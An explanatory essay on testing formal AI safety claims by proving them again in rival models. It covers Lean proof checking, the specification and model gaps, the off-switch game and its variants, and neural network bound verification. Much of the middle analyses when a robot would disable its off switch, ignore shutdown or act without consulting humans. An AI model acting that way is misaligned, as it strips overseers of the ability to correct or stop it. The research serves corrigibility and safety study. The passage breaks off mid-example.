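# Proving the same AI safety claim under different mathematical models

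## Formal safety claims and the models behind them

A formal safety claim is a theorem about a mathematical model of an AI system. It has the form "if assumptions A hold, the modelled system has property P", where P is a safety property, for example that a robot arm never enters the space where a worker stands. Engineers prove such claims because a test covers only the case that they run, while a theorem covers every case that the model admits. The guarantee extends to the real system only as far as A is true of that system, and A nearly always contains simplifications made to keep the mathematics workable.

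One way to find out how much a safety claim depends on a simplification is to prove it again in a rival model, a second mathematical description of the same system that replaces at least one assumption of the first with an incompatible one. The second model might use a computer's rounded numbers instead of exact real numbers, or assume that an opponent chooses the inputs instead of chance. Philosophers dispute whether agreement between two such proofs confirms anything. That question makes sense only once it is clear what a single proof establishes and where relying on it can go wrong.

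### A two-pixel classifier

Suppose a classifier takes the brightness of two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1. It computes the score $s = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.7$ and outputs "stop sign" when the score is above zero. For the image (0.7, 0.3), the score is 1.2. The safety claim is that the output stays the same for every image whose pixels are each within 0.1 of this one. Changing the first pixel by 0.1 moves the score by at most 0.2, and changing the second by 0.1 moves it by at most 0.3, so the score never drops below 0.7, which proves the claim. The same reasoning works for any distance below 0.24, because 5 × 0.24 = 1.2. A real image classifier has millions of weights and a much more complicated score, and programs called neural network verifiers compute the bounds, but the theorems have the same form.

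The claim can fail in four places. The first is the proof, which may contain a mistake. Suppose it multiplies the distance by the largest weight, 3, instead of the sum of the weights' sizes, 5. The proof would then appear to cover a distance of 0.3, since 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, which is less than 1.2. But the image (0.4, 0.6) lies within that distance and scores −0.3.

The specification of P may not capture what people wanted. Tilting a stop sign by a few degrees changes the pixels along its edge by much more than 0.1, so the theorem no longer applies, although any driver would want the answer to stay the same. P also requires only that the answer stay constant, so if the classifier is wrong about the original image, the theorem guarantees that it is wrong about all the neighbours too.

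The mathematical model may also be inaccurate. The proof used exact arithmetic, but computer chips round their results. The rounding error here is tiny compared with the margin of 0.7, but a large network may have almost no margin. Even a faultless model may not match the product. For example, an engineer may have retrained the classifier after the proof, or installed a camera driver that brightens every picture before the classifier receives it.

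*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinctions for software in general. It separates an evaluation gap (the program breaks its written requirements in a case that the checks missed), a requirement gap (the written requirements differ from what people want) and a model gap (the assumed conditions differ from the real ones). A sound proof closes only the evaluation gap. The model gap includes both false idealisations and mismatches with the deployed product, which are worth separating because they require different work. A second proof in a rival model can expose a false idealisation, but only inspecting the product will reveal that it has the wrong weights.

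If the proof, the specification, the model and the match all hold up, the deployed system has the safety that its designers wanted. It can lack that safety only if at least one of them has failed. So the doubt about the claim, meaning the probability, given everything known, that it is false of the deployed system, is at most a sum:

$$\text{doubt} \le p_{\text{proof}} + p_{\text{specification}} + p_{\text{model}} + p_{\text{match}}$$

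Driving $p_{\text{proof}}$ to zero leaves the rest of the sum where it was.

### How computers took over the checking

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, a program called a proof assistant does the checking, and the one most popular with mathematicians is Lean. Until recently, people had to write these proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which AI had generated 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

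A still larger case, the classification of finite simple groups, followed in October. The classification is a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, too long for any single reader to vouch for every step. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff, directing dozens of AI agents, turned the proof into about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and omitted hypotheses. But in 34 places the team had to resolve a more serious departure from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a step where Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, found an issue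 in a published argument and took another route.

The classification survived all this, which speaks well of the mathematicians who built it. Its survival offers less reassurance about a safety proof that only a handful of colleagues have read.

A little risk remains in the checker. Lean relies on a small program, the kernel, to check every proof. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns sequences of whole numbers. The disproof exploited a bug in the kernel. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports that his team pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report, and that the false proof had also passed a week-old version of a second, independently written checker, which had a different bug.

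Lean has since gained a kernel called con-leche with its own machine-checked proof of consistency. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, lists the consistency of set theory among that proof's assumptions and warns that the compiler and runtime used to build the kernel might still have bugs. Breitner (2026), who created con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* that people turned to the kernel to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026.

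Experience with software suggests that once a proof is sound, the remaining errors are in the specification or in unverified code. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reviews the problems that people had found in it. All were in the specification or in the unverified code around the proof, and most were in the last stage, which prints the assembly instructions. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) also reports non-trivial bugs in the specifications of code that had already passed verification. One of its bug reports led Amazon Web Services to audit a whole group of its libraries.

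### What the checker leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how easily the two can differ. Fermat's Last Theorem is false if it is written in Lean as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, $a^n + b^n \ne c^n$", because Lean's natural numbers include zero and $0^n + 0^n = 0^n$. An expert would spot this at once. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is harder to check because it rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the ones for the 26 exceptional groups, called sporadic groups. According to the post, by far the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom managed to prove the theorem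 with them.

That evidence can miss errors that matter for safety. A mistake that makes a statement weaker or empty also makes it easier to prove, so it is harder to notice than a mistake that makes the statement false and blocks the proof. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI systems that translate ordinary mathematical reasoning into Lean, giving them deliberately wrong steps. One step began from $3^x = 5$ and concluded that $3^{x+2} = 51$, when the right value is 45. The translator made $x$ a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so anything follows from that assumption, and Lean would accept a proof of the translated step.

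All four specially trained translators often turned false steps into provable statements in this way, and those that were better at translating correct steps did it more often. The four general-purpose models did it much less. A safety theorem with assumptions that nothing can satisfy would pass a proof checker in the same way.

A better checker will not close this gap completely. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) points out that when the requirement is a formal object, such as a data format, one can sometimes prove that the formal version is equivalent to it. But when the requirement is a regulation or an engineering judgement in ordinary language, there is generally nothing to prove equivalence with, so a person has to decide whether the formal version matches it.

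A formal model can also fail to match the system it is meant to describe. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case in which researchers asked the AI model Claude for a formal model of Etcd's version of Raft, a method by which several computers keep a shared record consistent. Claude essentially reproduced the textbook model from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Such specifications from leading AI models scored near 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the actual code.

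One can always add detail to a model, but no proof inside the larger model can settle whether it still leaves out something that matters. Krentsel and colleagues allow an exception for small closed worlds. An 8-bit adder has only 65,536 pairs of inputs, and the requirement is exactly $(x + y) \bmod 256$. If no other property of the adder matters, both the requirement gap and the model gap close. They reopen if its timing or its behaviour in heat matters too.

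### The dispute over unrealistic assumptions

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that a proof's dependence on a model and its assumptions is not a weakness, because it makes clear what the evidence covers. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, are divided, and some doubt that theorems will help much.

They argue that no one can prove anything about a system in a complicated real environment without making false assumptions. For example, an engineer who has never seen resonance bring down a bridge might try to prove that a bridge is safe. If the bridge is in fact unsafe, any proof the engineer finds will rest on a model that omits the danger.

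Suppose a team has a correct, machine-checked proof that its training process produces a system that accepts correction. The proof models training as a smooth flow governed by differential equations, but real training moves in steps of finite size. At a saddle point, where the path can run off to either side, a single step can land on the wrong side, and training then produces a different system from the one the proof describes.

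Defenders of theory respond to the bridge example by arguing that resonance already appears in the simplest model of a vibrating body. A proof that the bridge stays stable under any force within stated, realistic limits of strength and frequency would have covered resonance even if the engineer had never heard of it.

They add that an assumption can be slightly false. A theorist can calculate how much the conclusion changes when reality departs from the assumption by a given amount, and then measure the actual departure. In the two-pixel example, a rounding error of less than 0.7 in the score is harmless. A theorist can also start with a modest result, test it, and prove it again from weaker assumptions, so a precondition that fails in practice is a reason to look for a better one. Computer science offers some encouragement, since results about idealised machines carry over to real computers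 with modest adjustments.

The sceptics reply that connecting the mathematics to the world will always require an assumption that nobody can make precise, for instance that a person thinking for a day falls within the class of reasoners the theorem covers. They would rather spend the effort testing systems and correcting them. The defenders answer that trial and error is a poor plan when a single failure may leave no chance to try again, and that experimental results can't be extended beyond the cases tested without some theory.

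Much of this disagreement depends on whether anyone can bound the damage a false assumption does. People can do this for rounding, but nobody has a bound for the assumption about a person thinking for a day, so the sceptics have the stronger argument there. The saddle-point example supports both sides. A correct proof failed, but a second attempt that used finite steps instead of the smooth flow had a good chance of exposing the failure before anyone ran the system.

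### Basic notions and four changes of model

A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation, or the probability that it takes each action. In many models the agent receives a reward after each action, a number its designers intend as a measure of how well it is doing. Learning means finding a policy that collects a lot of reward. A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to one. Draws from a distribution are independent if no draw changes the chances of another, as with repeated rolls of a die. An adversary is an imagined opponent who picks the inputs or events that do the most harm.

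A theorist can vary a model in several ways, such as making it continuous or discrete. A continuous model lets quantities and time vary smoothly, while a discrete one moves in steps and allows only separate values. If each pixel of the small classifier has 256 brightness levels, a program can try all 65,536 images. If brightness is a real number, there are infinitely many images, so the proof needs an argument like the one above.

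Models also differ in how many policies or programs they allow. An argument that considers each candidate separately and adds up the risks of error across candidates may work for a thousand of them but fail for infinitely many.

A claim can be false for worst-case inputs but hold with high probability for random ones. At a distance of 0.3, the claim about the classifier is false against an adversary, who will pick the image (0.4, 0.6). If each pixel instead shifts by an independent random amount, uniformly distributed between −0.3 and 0.3, the answer stays the same with probability 47/48. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, uses both kinds of model for shields, which are components that keep an agent from taking unsafe actions. One kind of shield comes from a two-player game in which the environment may make any move the rules allow. The other comes from a Markov decision process,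 in which the current situation and the agent's action determine the probabilities of what happens next. He used the second kind for automated parking, with a pedestrian as part of the model.

Finally, a theorem may describe what happens as the amount of data grows without limit, or what happens after a fixed number of observations. As the classifier is tested on more and more random shifts, the share of changed answers approaches 1/48. After 100 tests, there is still about one chance in eight that no answer has changed.

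## How to carry a claim from one model to another

To test a safety claim in a rival model, a theorist starts from the existing proof, lists every assumption, and marks which ones are doubtful and which ones the proof uses. The theorist then replaces one assumption, restates the safety property so that it means the same thing in the new model, and looks for a proof or a counterexample there.

The two-pixel classifier shows how the marking works. Its proof came with four assumptions: the chip computes the score exactly, the weights are 2 and −3, brightness can take any value between 0 and 1, and neither pixel shifts by more than 0.1. Rounding can make the first assumption false, retraining can make the second false, and the third is false for a camera that records only 256 levels of brightness. But the proof doesn't need brightness to be continuous, because it multiplies the size of a shift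 by the size of a weight, which works for any shift. So the theorist can ignore the false assumption about brightness but should have someone inspect the weights. The theorist also needs a rival model to replace the assumption of exact arithmetic, because that assumption is false and the proof relies on it.

Software can do much of the marking for longer proofs. Anyone with a proof in Lean can weaken an assumption and see which step fails. *Anatomy of a Formal Proof* (2024) tries this on a result about vector spaces, whose number systems allow division by anything except zero. The proof never divides, so it should work without that assumption. Lean first rejected a step that swaps the order of two multiplications, which some number systems do not permit. Assuming that the order makes no difference fixed that step, but another still failed. Once the assumptions covered that step too, Lean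 accepted the unchanged proof for a more general theorem.

*Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (2016) gives an algorithm for models of machines that move in steps. It searches for a small part of the model that is enough to prove the safety property. If a doubtful assumption lies outside that part, the claim does not depend on it. But if removing an assumption breaks a proof, the claim may still be provable without it in another way.

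It is best to replace one assumption at a time, since otherwise nobody can tell which change made the claim fail.

Researchers in secure compilation have closely studied how to restate a property in another model, which is harder than it looks. A compiler translates a program from one language into another, so it also moves the program from one model to another. *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (2019) uses a relation between runs of the original program and runs of the compiled one to translate properties between the two. In this field, "safety property" has a narrow meaning, which is a property whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps. A translated property may not be a safety property, and the closest safety property that includes all of its runs then allows additional ones, which makes the guarantee weaker.

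Some properties concern several runs at once. We can check "the arm never enters the worker's space" one run at a time, but to check "nobody can work out the password from the output" we have to compare runs with different passwords. Suppose one model allows a program to print any digit, whatever the secret digit is, and in a second model the program always prints the secret digit. The first model allows every run of the second, but the second reveals the secret. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018) therefore requires a translation to preserve the whole set of runs exactly if it is to preserve such properties. Claims about averages need similar care, because an average also depends on how often each run occurs.

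### Transfer theorem, fresh proof or counterexample

A transfer theorem is a proof that whatever holds in one model also holds, perhaps with a stated loss, in another. For the classifier, anything true of every image in the continuous model is also true of every image with 256 brightness levels, because the continuous model includes those images. Going the other way involves a small loss. Each pixel of a continuous image is within 1/510 of one of the 256 levels, and moving both pixels that far changes the score by at most 5/510, which is just under 0.01. So if every 256-level image within 0.102 of the original scores above 0.01, every continuous image within 0.1 of it scores above zero. Numerical analysts have theorems of this type for rounding errors, and learning theorists have some that extend results about an opponent who fixes every move in advance to one who reacts to the learner.

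A fresh proof works directly in the second model, without using the first. With 256 brightness levels, there are 2,704 images within 0.1 of (0.7, 0.3), and a program can compute the score of each and find that all are positive.

A transfer theorem and a fresh proof protect against different mistakes. If a theorist had started from the faulty proof that used 3 instead of 5, a transfer theorem would have carried its false claim into the 256-level model. A program that tried the images one by one would have found the counterexample (0.4, 0.6), which is a 256-level image. But a transfer theorem covers every claim of a certain type, including claims nobody has thought of yet, and it explains why the difference between the models is harmless. A fresh proof settles only one claim, and it may work for reasons unrelated to the original proof.

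A counterexample in the new model shows that the claim does not follow from what the two models have in common. If the theorist replaced only one assumption, the original result depends on that assumption, and someone must then check whether it is true of the deployed system. If it is, the claim still holds, and the engineers know which condition to monitor. If it is not, the original theorem gives no assurance about this system, although the counterexample often suggests a weaker theorem that is true. If the theorist finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, the claim is merely unproved in the new model.

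### Changed claims and failed claims

A claim can seem to hold in a new model because someone has weakened it without saying so, or seem to fail because someone has strengthened it. One way to check is to describe a particular behaviour of the real system in both models and see whether it counts as safe in both. By this check, the worst-case and random-shift claims about the classifier are different, because the image (0.4, 0.6) refutes the worst-case claim but is compatible with the random-shift one.

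Research on shutting down AI systems has a less obvious case of a claim changing between models. The philosopher Elliott Thornley requires an agent to shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, and not to prevent or cause the press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) limits these requirements to specified circumstances, extends them from button presses to any request to shut down, and drops the ban on causing such requests. If an agent finds that its own actions are leading to a catastrophe and prompts its operators to switch it off, it breaks Thornley's rule against causing the press but satisfies the new requirements. The new requirements may well be better, but a proof that an agent meets them does not confirm an earlier proof about Thornley's.

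### Choosing the rival model

A useful rival model changes an assumption that the result might depend on, but still contains whatever the claim is about. Most possible rivals would teach a theorist nothing. If the proof never used an assumption, the claim will still hold when that assumption is replaced, and the agreement between the models will look like support for the claim without providing any.

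*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) offers a way to check whether a model can be used to test an argument. In its example, Alice has built a rocket that points at the Moon, and Bob argues that it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. To be useful for testing Bob's argument, a model has to represent where the rocket points and where the Moon is, let the Moon move, and include some way to work out how long the trip takes. It can be badly inaccurate in other respects, but a model that holds the Moon still can't be used to test the argument, even if the rest of its physics is accurate.

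Kovarik and colleagues apply the method to the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme by a powerful enough AI system, would end in human extinction. A model that gives the system one action labelled "help" and another labelled "harm" can't test this, because the argument is about how hard it is to specify help and harm. The system must be able to take apart almost anything in its environment, and some outcomes must represent extinction. The system must also have some way around its restrictions, for instance because they are physical parts of the environment that it can damage. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and each makes the model more complicated, yet experts must still be able to solve it. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that it might be exceedingly difficult to meet all these demands together.

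The same check rules out some models of shutdown. If the off switch in a model always works, we cannot use the model to test whether a machine would disable the switch. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives every option a variable that records whether the machine shuts down, and gives the machine one action that blocks its shutdown and another that causes it.

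### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved that a machine can have a reason to let people switch it off if it is uncertain about what they want.

Their model has a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is $U$. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot aims to maximize the human's payoff. It can act without consulting the human, which yields $U$, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also defer by proposing the action and waiting. The human then either allows the action, which yields $U$, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

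Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If the robot defers to a human who always judges correctly, the bad action never happens, so deferring is worth 0.6. In general, the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options is

$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\ \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\,\}$$

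The advantage of deferring is the smaller of the expected gain from good actions and the expected loss from bad ones. In the example these are 0.6 and 0.4, so the advantage is 0.4. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

The theorem assumes that the human knows $U$ and always chooses correctly, that asking loses no utility, that the robot maximises expected value, and that it can't go ahead after a refusal. There is a single decision, and the human's answer is the robot's only source of information about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide.

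The proof depends far more on the assumption that the human is faultless than on the other assumptions. With a faultless human, deferring yields +1 if the action is good and 0 if it is bad, and neither acting nor switching off does better in either case. The robot therefore loses nothing by deferring, whatever probabilities it assigns, even if it looks only at the worst case. A rival model should therefore begin with the assumption of a faultless human.

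One such rival treats the human's choice as random. If the robot gets to go ahead with the same probability $q$ whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth $0.2q$, which is never more than acting is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this calculation to show that the human's choice has to depend on $U$. An engineer can learn little from it about real overseers, however, because the model leaves out the judgement that makes a person worth asking.

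A better rival keeps the judgement and makes it fallible. Suppose the human errs with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

$$0.6(1-e) - 0.4e = 0.6 - e$$

Deferring beats acting only while $e$ is below 0.4. If the robot believes the action is good with probability $p$, where $p$ is at least one half, the same calculation gives a limit of $1 - p$. A robot that is 99% confident defers only to a human who errs less than 1% of the time, and a robot that is certain defers only to a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the last point in general. They do not regard all such refusals as faults, since a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not let the child switch it off.

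Making the robot very uncertain does not solve the problem, because it may then defer when acting would be better. If the action's true probability of being good is 0.9 and the human errs 20% of the time, acting is worth 0.8 and deferring 0.7. A robot programmed to estimate this probability at 0.6 will still defer, losing 0.1 of value each time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that the loss from extra uncertainty grew as the robot had more actions to choose from.

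Their analysis of human error assumed a bell-shaped distribution for $U$ and a specific formula that makes costly errors rarer. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed both assumptions. They described an erring human as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite goal, and showed that five numbers are enough to find the robot's best choice: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the human judges correctly in each of those cases. (One term of the printed theorem has a wrong subscript, but the proof below it has the right one.)

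The single error rate $e$ combines two kinds of mistake that affect the robot's choice differently. If the human wrongly refuses good actions with probability $r$ and wrongly approves bad ones with probability $b$, deferring is worth $0.6(1-r) - 0.4b$. When the human approves everything, deferring is worth 0.2, the same as acting, so wrong approvals alone can remove the advantage of deferring but cannot make it worse than acting. Wrong refusals can make it worse, and with no wrong approvals this happens when $r$ exceeds two thirds. An overseer who is too cautious therefore gives the robot a reason to bypass oversight.

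Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) gave a new proof of part of the result in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. They objected that a human who sometimes tries to minimise utility is implausible, and that the robot in Wängberg and colleagues' model never learns what the human prefers. In their model, the human sends the robot a list of choices, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto, and the robot estimates the human's tastes with a machine learning method. The human's choices are close to random when two options are nearly equal. They again found that the robot refrains from disabling the switch only if it is uncertain about the human's utility. Their derivation also makes an auxiliary assumption by replacing the robot's lopsided distribution with a bell curve.

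### Wrong priors, private information and other decision rules

None of these models includes a mistake in the robot's own programming. Carey (2017) included one in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a machine learns what a person wants from what the person does. In Carey's game, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. The human knows the values and recommends an action. In one game out of ten, the robot's reward function contains a sign error, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. In 5% of all games, it does this when the true value is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the human's expected payoff. Since the human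 can never gain more than 2, the expected payoff is negative.

An ordinary shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty robot calculates that it should ignore it. If the engineers force the robot to obey, the human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot does something else. The result is then 1 in nine out of ten cases and 0 in the other, for an average of 0.9. The gain disappears if the robot can avoid the states in which the shutdown instruction works.

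Carey notes that a wrong prior, meaning wrong probabilities before any evidence, causes the same trouble, as the small example shows. Suppose a programming mistake makes the robot certain that the action is good, and the human errs 1% of the time. The robot calculates a value of 1 for acting and 0.99 for deferring, so it acts. The human then gets 0.2 on average, instead of the 0.59 that deferring would give. The original theorem still holds, because it guarantees a positive advantage only if the robot gives some probability to the action being bad. But no designer can guarantee that a program with an unknown mistake will meet that condition.

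Carey also changed the claim. The original theorem concerns the robot's gain as the robot itself calculates it, while Carey asked whether any strategy gives the human a positive result. Carey's question is the better one for safety, since a faulty robot's calculation is unreliable. His remedy is a small shutdown module with verified code, which would have to work even if the prior or the reward function were wrong.

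Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, kept the perfectly rational human and the correct probabilities but let each side know things that the other does not. In one of their examples, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, which only the human knows. The deletion code is of a legacy or a modern type, which only the assistant knows. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

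| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. The human's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff of running the code is −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it is +2. Half the games yield 0 and half yield 2 on average, so the overall value is 1. The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. The human can then infer that the code is modern whenever the assistant asks, and approves only on version 2.0. The value is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the highest of any pair of policies. The best assistant therefore acts without asking a perfectly rational human half the time, and in one of those cases it runs code that a fully informed human would have stopped.

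The counterexample comes with a repaired theorem. If the assistant's observations add nothing to what the human's observations already reveal about the situation, then in some optimal pair of policies the assistant always defers. The original game is the special case in which the human knows everything relevant. The repaired theorem requires only that the human know as much as the assistant does, but that is still demanding when the assistant has more sensors and reads faster.

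Partly correcting the human's lack of information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When the human sees the full number, the best policy is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking, and the best achievable payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Garber and colleagues prove that extra information for either side never lowers this payoff, so the claim about payoffs still holds in the new model, but the claim about deference does not. Anyone who had treated them as one claim would have to choose which to keep. Garber and colleagues also point out that the payoff in a model may leave out some of what people care about.

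They still assumed that asking has no cost. They credit Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing that the main off-switch results need this assumption. In the small example, a cost of $c$ per question lowers the value of deferring to $0.6 - e - c$, so the error rate plus the cost must stay below 0.4. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) combines costs with private information on both sides. In its model, asking is a pure loss if the human responds by trusting the machine, but if the human responds with real oversight, asking brings the value of the correction minus the costs of asking and overseeing.

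*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) challenges the robot's decision rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their result to a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which implies that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Good's theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their probabilities by the standard rule. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes sometimes do better, by their own standards, by avoiding evidence that might mislead them. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a real machine would only approximate it. And if an agent gives any probability to updating wrongly, there is some situation in which it should turn down free information.

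How much this matters depends on what deferring means. In the original game, the human's refusal takes effect automatically, and a cautious robot facing a faultless human still loses nothing by deferring. If the robot instead hears the human's answer and then decides what to do, whether it switches off depends on its own rule for updating its beliefs and choosing an action.

If the human can err, the robot's choice depends on its decision rule, even when refusals are automatic. With $e = 0.1$, deferring has the highest expected value, 0.5. But a robot that ranks options by their worst outcome would switch itself off, because the worst outcome is 0 for switching off and −1 for either acting or deferring (the human might approve a bad action). The claim that the robot defers therefore fails in this model, but the claim that it never bypasses the human still holds, and that may be the one a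 safety engineer needs.

Neth's other objection doesn't depend on an unusual decision theory. A robot called Rob must decide whether to book a hotel for Alice, and it considers every value from −10 to 90 equally likely. Booking is worth 40 on average, and deferring to Alice is worth 40.5 if her answers are never misleading. But Alice may mishear the question, lie, or deceive herself about what she likes. If her answer is misleading with probability $\epsilon$, deferring is worth $40.5 - 41\epsilon$, so Rob should book without asking once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%. Rob still has no reason to avoid hearing her answer, but at an error rate of 2% it would book regardless of what she said.

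One reply is that Rob is right to do so, since Alice's refusal is then more likely to be a mistake than a sign that the hotel is bad for her. Neth answers that this is reassuring only if Rob's prior is reasonable. The off-switch game was meant to avoid having to specify human values correctly, and a correct prior over human values is presumably just as hard to specify.

The reply is also wrong about the odds in the hotel example. At an error rate of 2%, a refusal is genuine about 84% of the time. Rob books anyway because it estimates that a good booking gains 45 on average and a bad one loses only 5. If those estimates come from a mistaken prior, nothing in the game corrects them.

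Together, the rival models narrow the original theorem. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), it holds for an agent that has good grounds for its uncertainty about its objective and correctly models people as the source of that objective. Even the need for uncertainty depends on the model. Benavoli and colleagues found uncertainty necessary, but their robot, like the original one, maximises the human's utility. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a framework by the computer scientist Aran Nayebi that secures shutdown and correction without uncertainty. That framework ranks objectives in strict order, so no gain on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one.

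### One theorem for many models

A theorist can try to prove a claim once, from assumptions weak enough to cover all the rival models, instead of testing it in each model separately. Neth doubts that this will be easy, because weak assumptions apply widely but prove little, and the guarantees that follow from stronger assumptions are more interesting but may not apply to real machines.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) uses a general framework in which $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages about $M$ objectives. Each objective gives a score between 0 and 1 to every state of the world, and there are at most $D$ states. The agents succeed if, for each objective, all their expected scores end up within $\varepsilon$ of one another with probability greater than $1 - \delta$. The framework does not assume that the agents start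 from the same prior, as CIRL does, or rely on a correct and unbiased human judge, as debate between AI systems does. It also allows for noisy messages, many agents and limited computing power.

He proves that fully rational agents can always reach agreement after a number of messages of the order of

$$MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

This generality can make the bound very large. For two agents, one objective and tolerances of 0.1, the second term is 1.28 million. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe the world, $D$ is $2^{100}$ and the first term is about $5 \times 10^{30}$. For one natural class of protocols, Nayebi proves that the worst-case amount of communication must grow in proportion to $D$ when the agents' priors differ, so no protocol in that class can avoid this growth.

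Generality is more useful for negative results. Nayebi also proves that, in the worst case, any protocol needs at least on the order of $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits of communication. He argues that if agreement takes this much communication for ideal agents, it can only be harder for real ones. Particular problems may be much easier than the worst case, though.

The property being proved has also changed. Agents can agree on a wrong score, and agreement about scores does not by itself make a robot leave its off switch alone. The framework also assumes that the set of states is finite and that the agents all know how each of them divides up the possibilities. A theorist who relies on it still has to check whether those assumptions are true of the system and whether the claim would hold without them.

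## From continuous models to machine arithmetic and sampled time

Most proofs about neural networks use real numbers, and many proofs about controllers assume the controller can react at every instant. Computers round their results, and they read sensors and change commands only at intervals. Exact arithmetic and instant reaction are good assumptions to replace in a rival model, because engineers can measure rounding errors and delays.

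### How a verifier bounds a network's output

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and usually applies a simple function to the sum. The most common such function, ReLU, replaces a negative sum with zero. Suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,2x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = 2h_2 - h_1$$

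The safety claim is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5.

The way to check this with the least computation is interval bound propagation, which carries a range of values through the network one layer at a time. The sum $2x_1 + x_2$ lies between 0 and 3, so $h_1$ does too. The difference $x_2 - x_1$ lies between −1 and 1, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 1. The output therefore lies between −3 and 2, which is too wide to prove the claim. The method allows $h_2$ to be 1 while $h_1$ is 0, but $h_2$ reaches 1 only when $x_2$ is 1, and then $h_1$ is at least 1.

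Splitting the problem into cases gives a better answer. If $x_2$ is no larger than $x_1$, then $h_2$ is 0 and $y$ is at most 0. Otherwise $y = x_2 - 4x_1$, which is at most 1, so the claim is true with 0.5 to spare.

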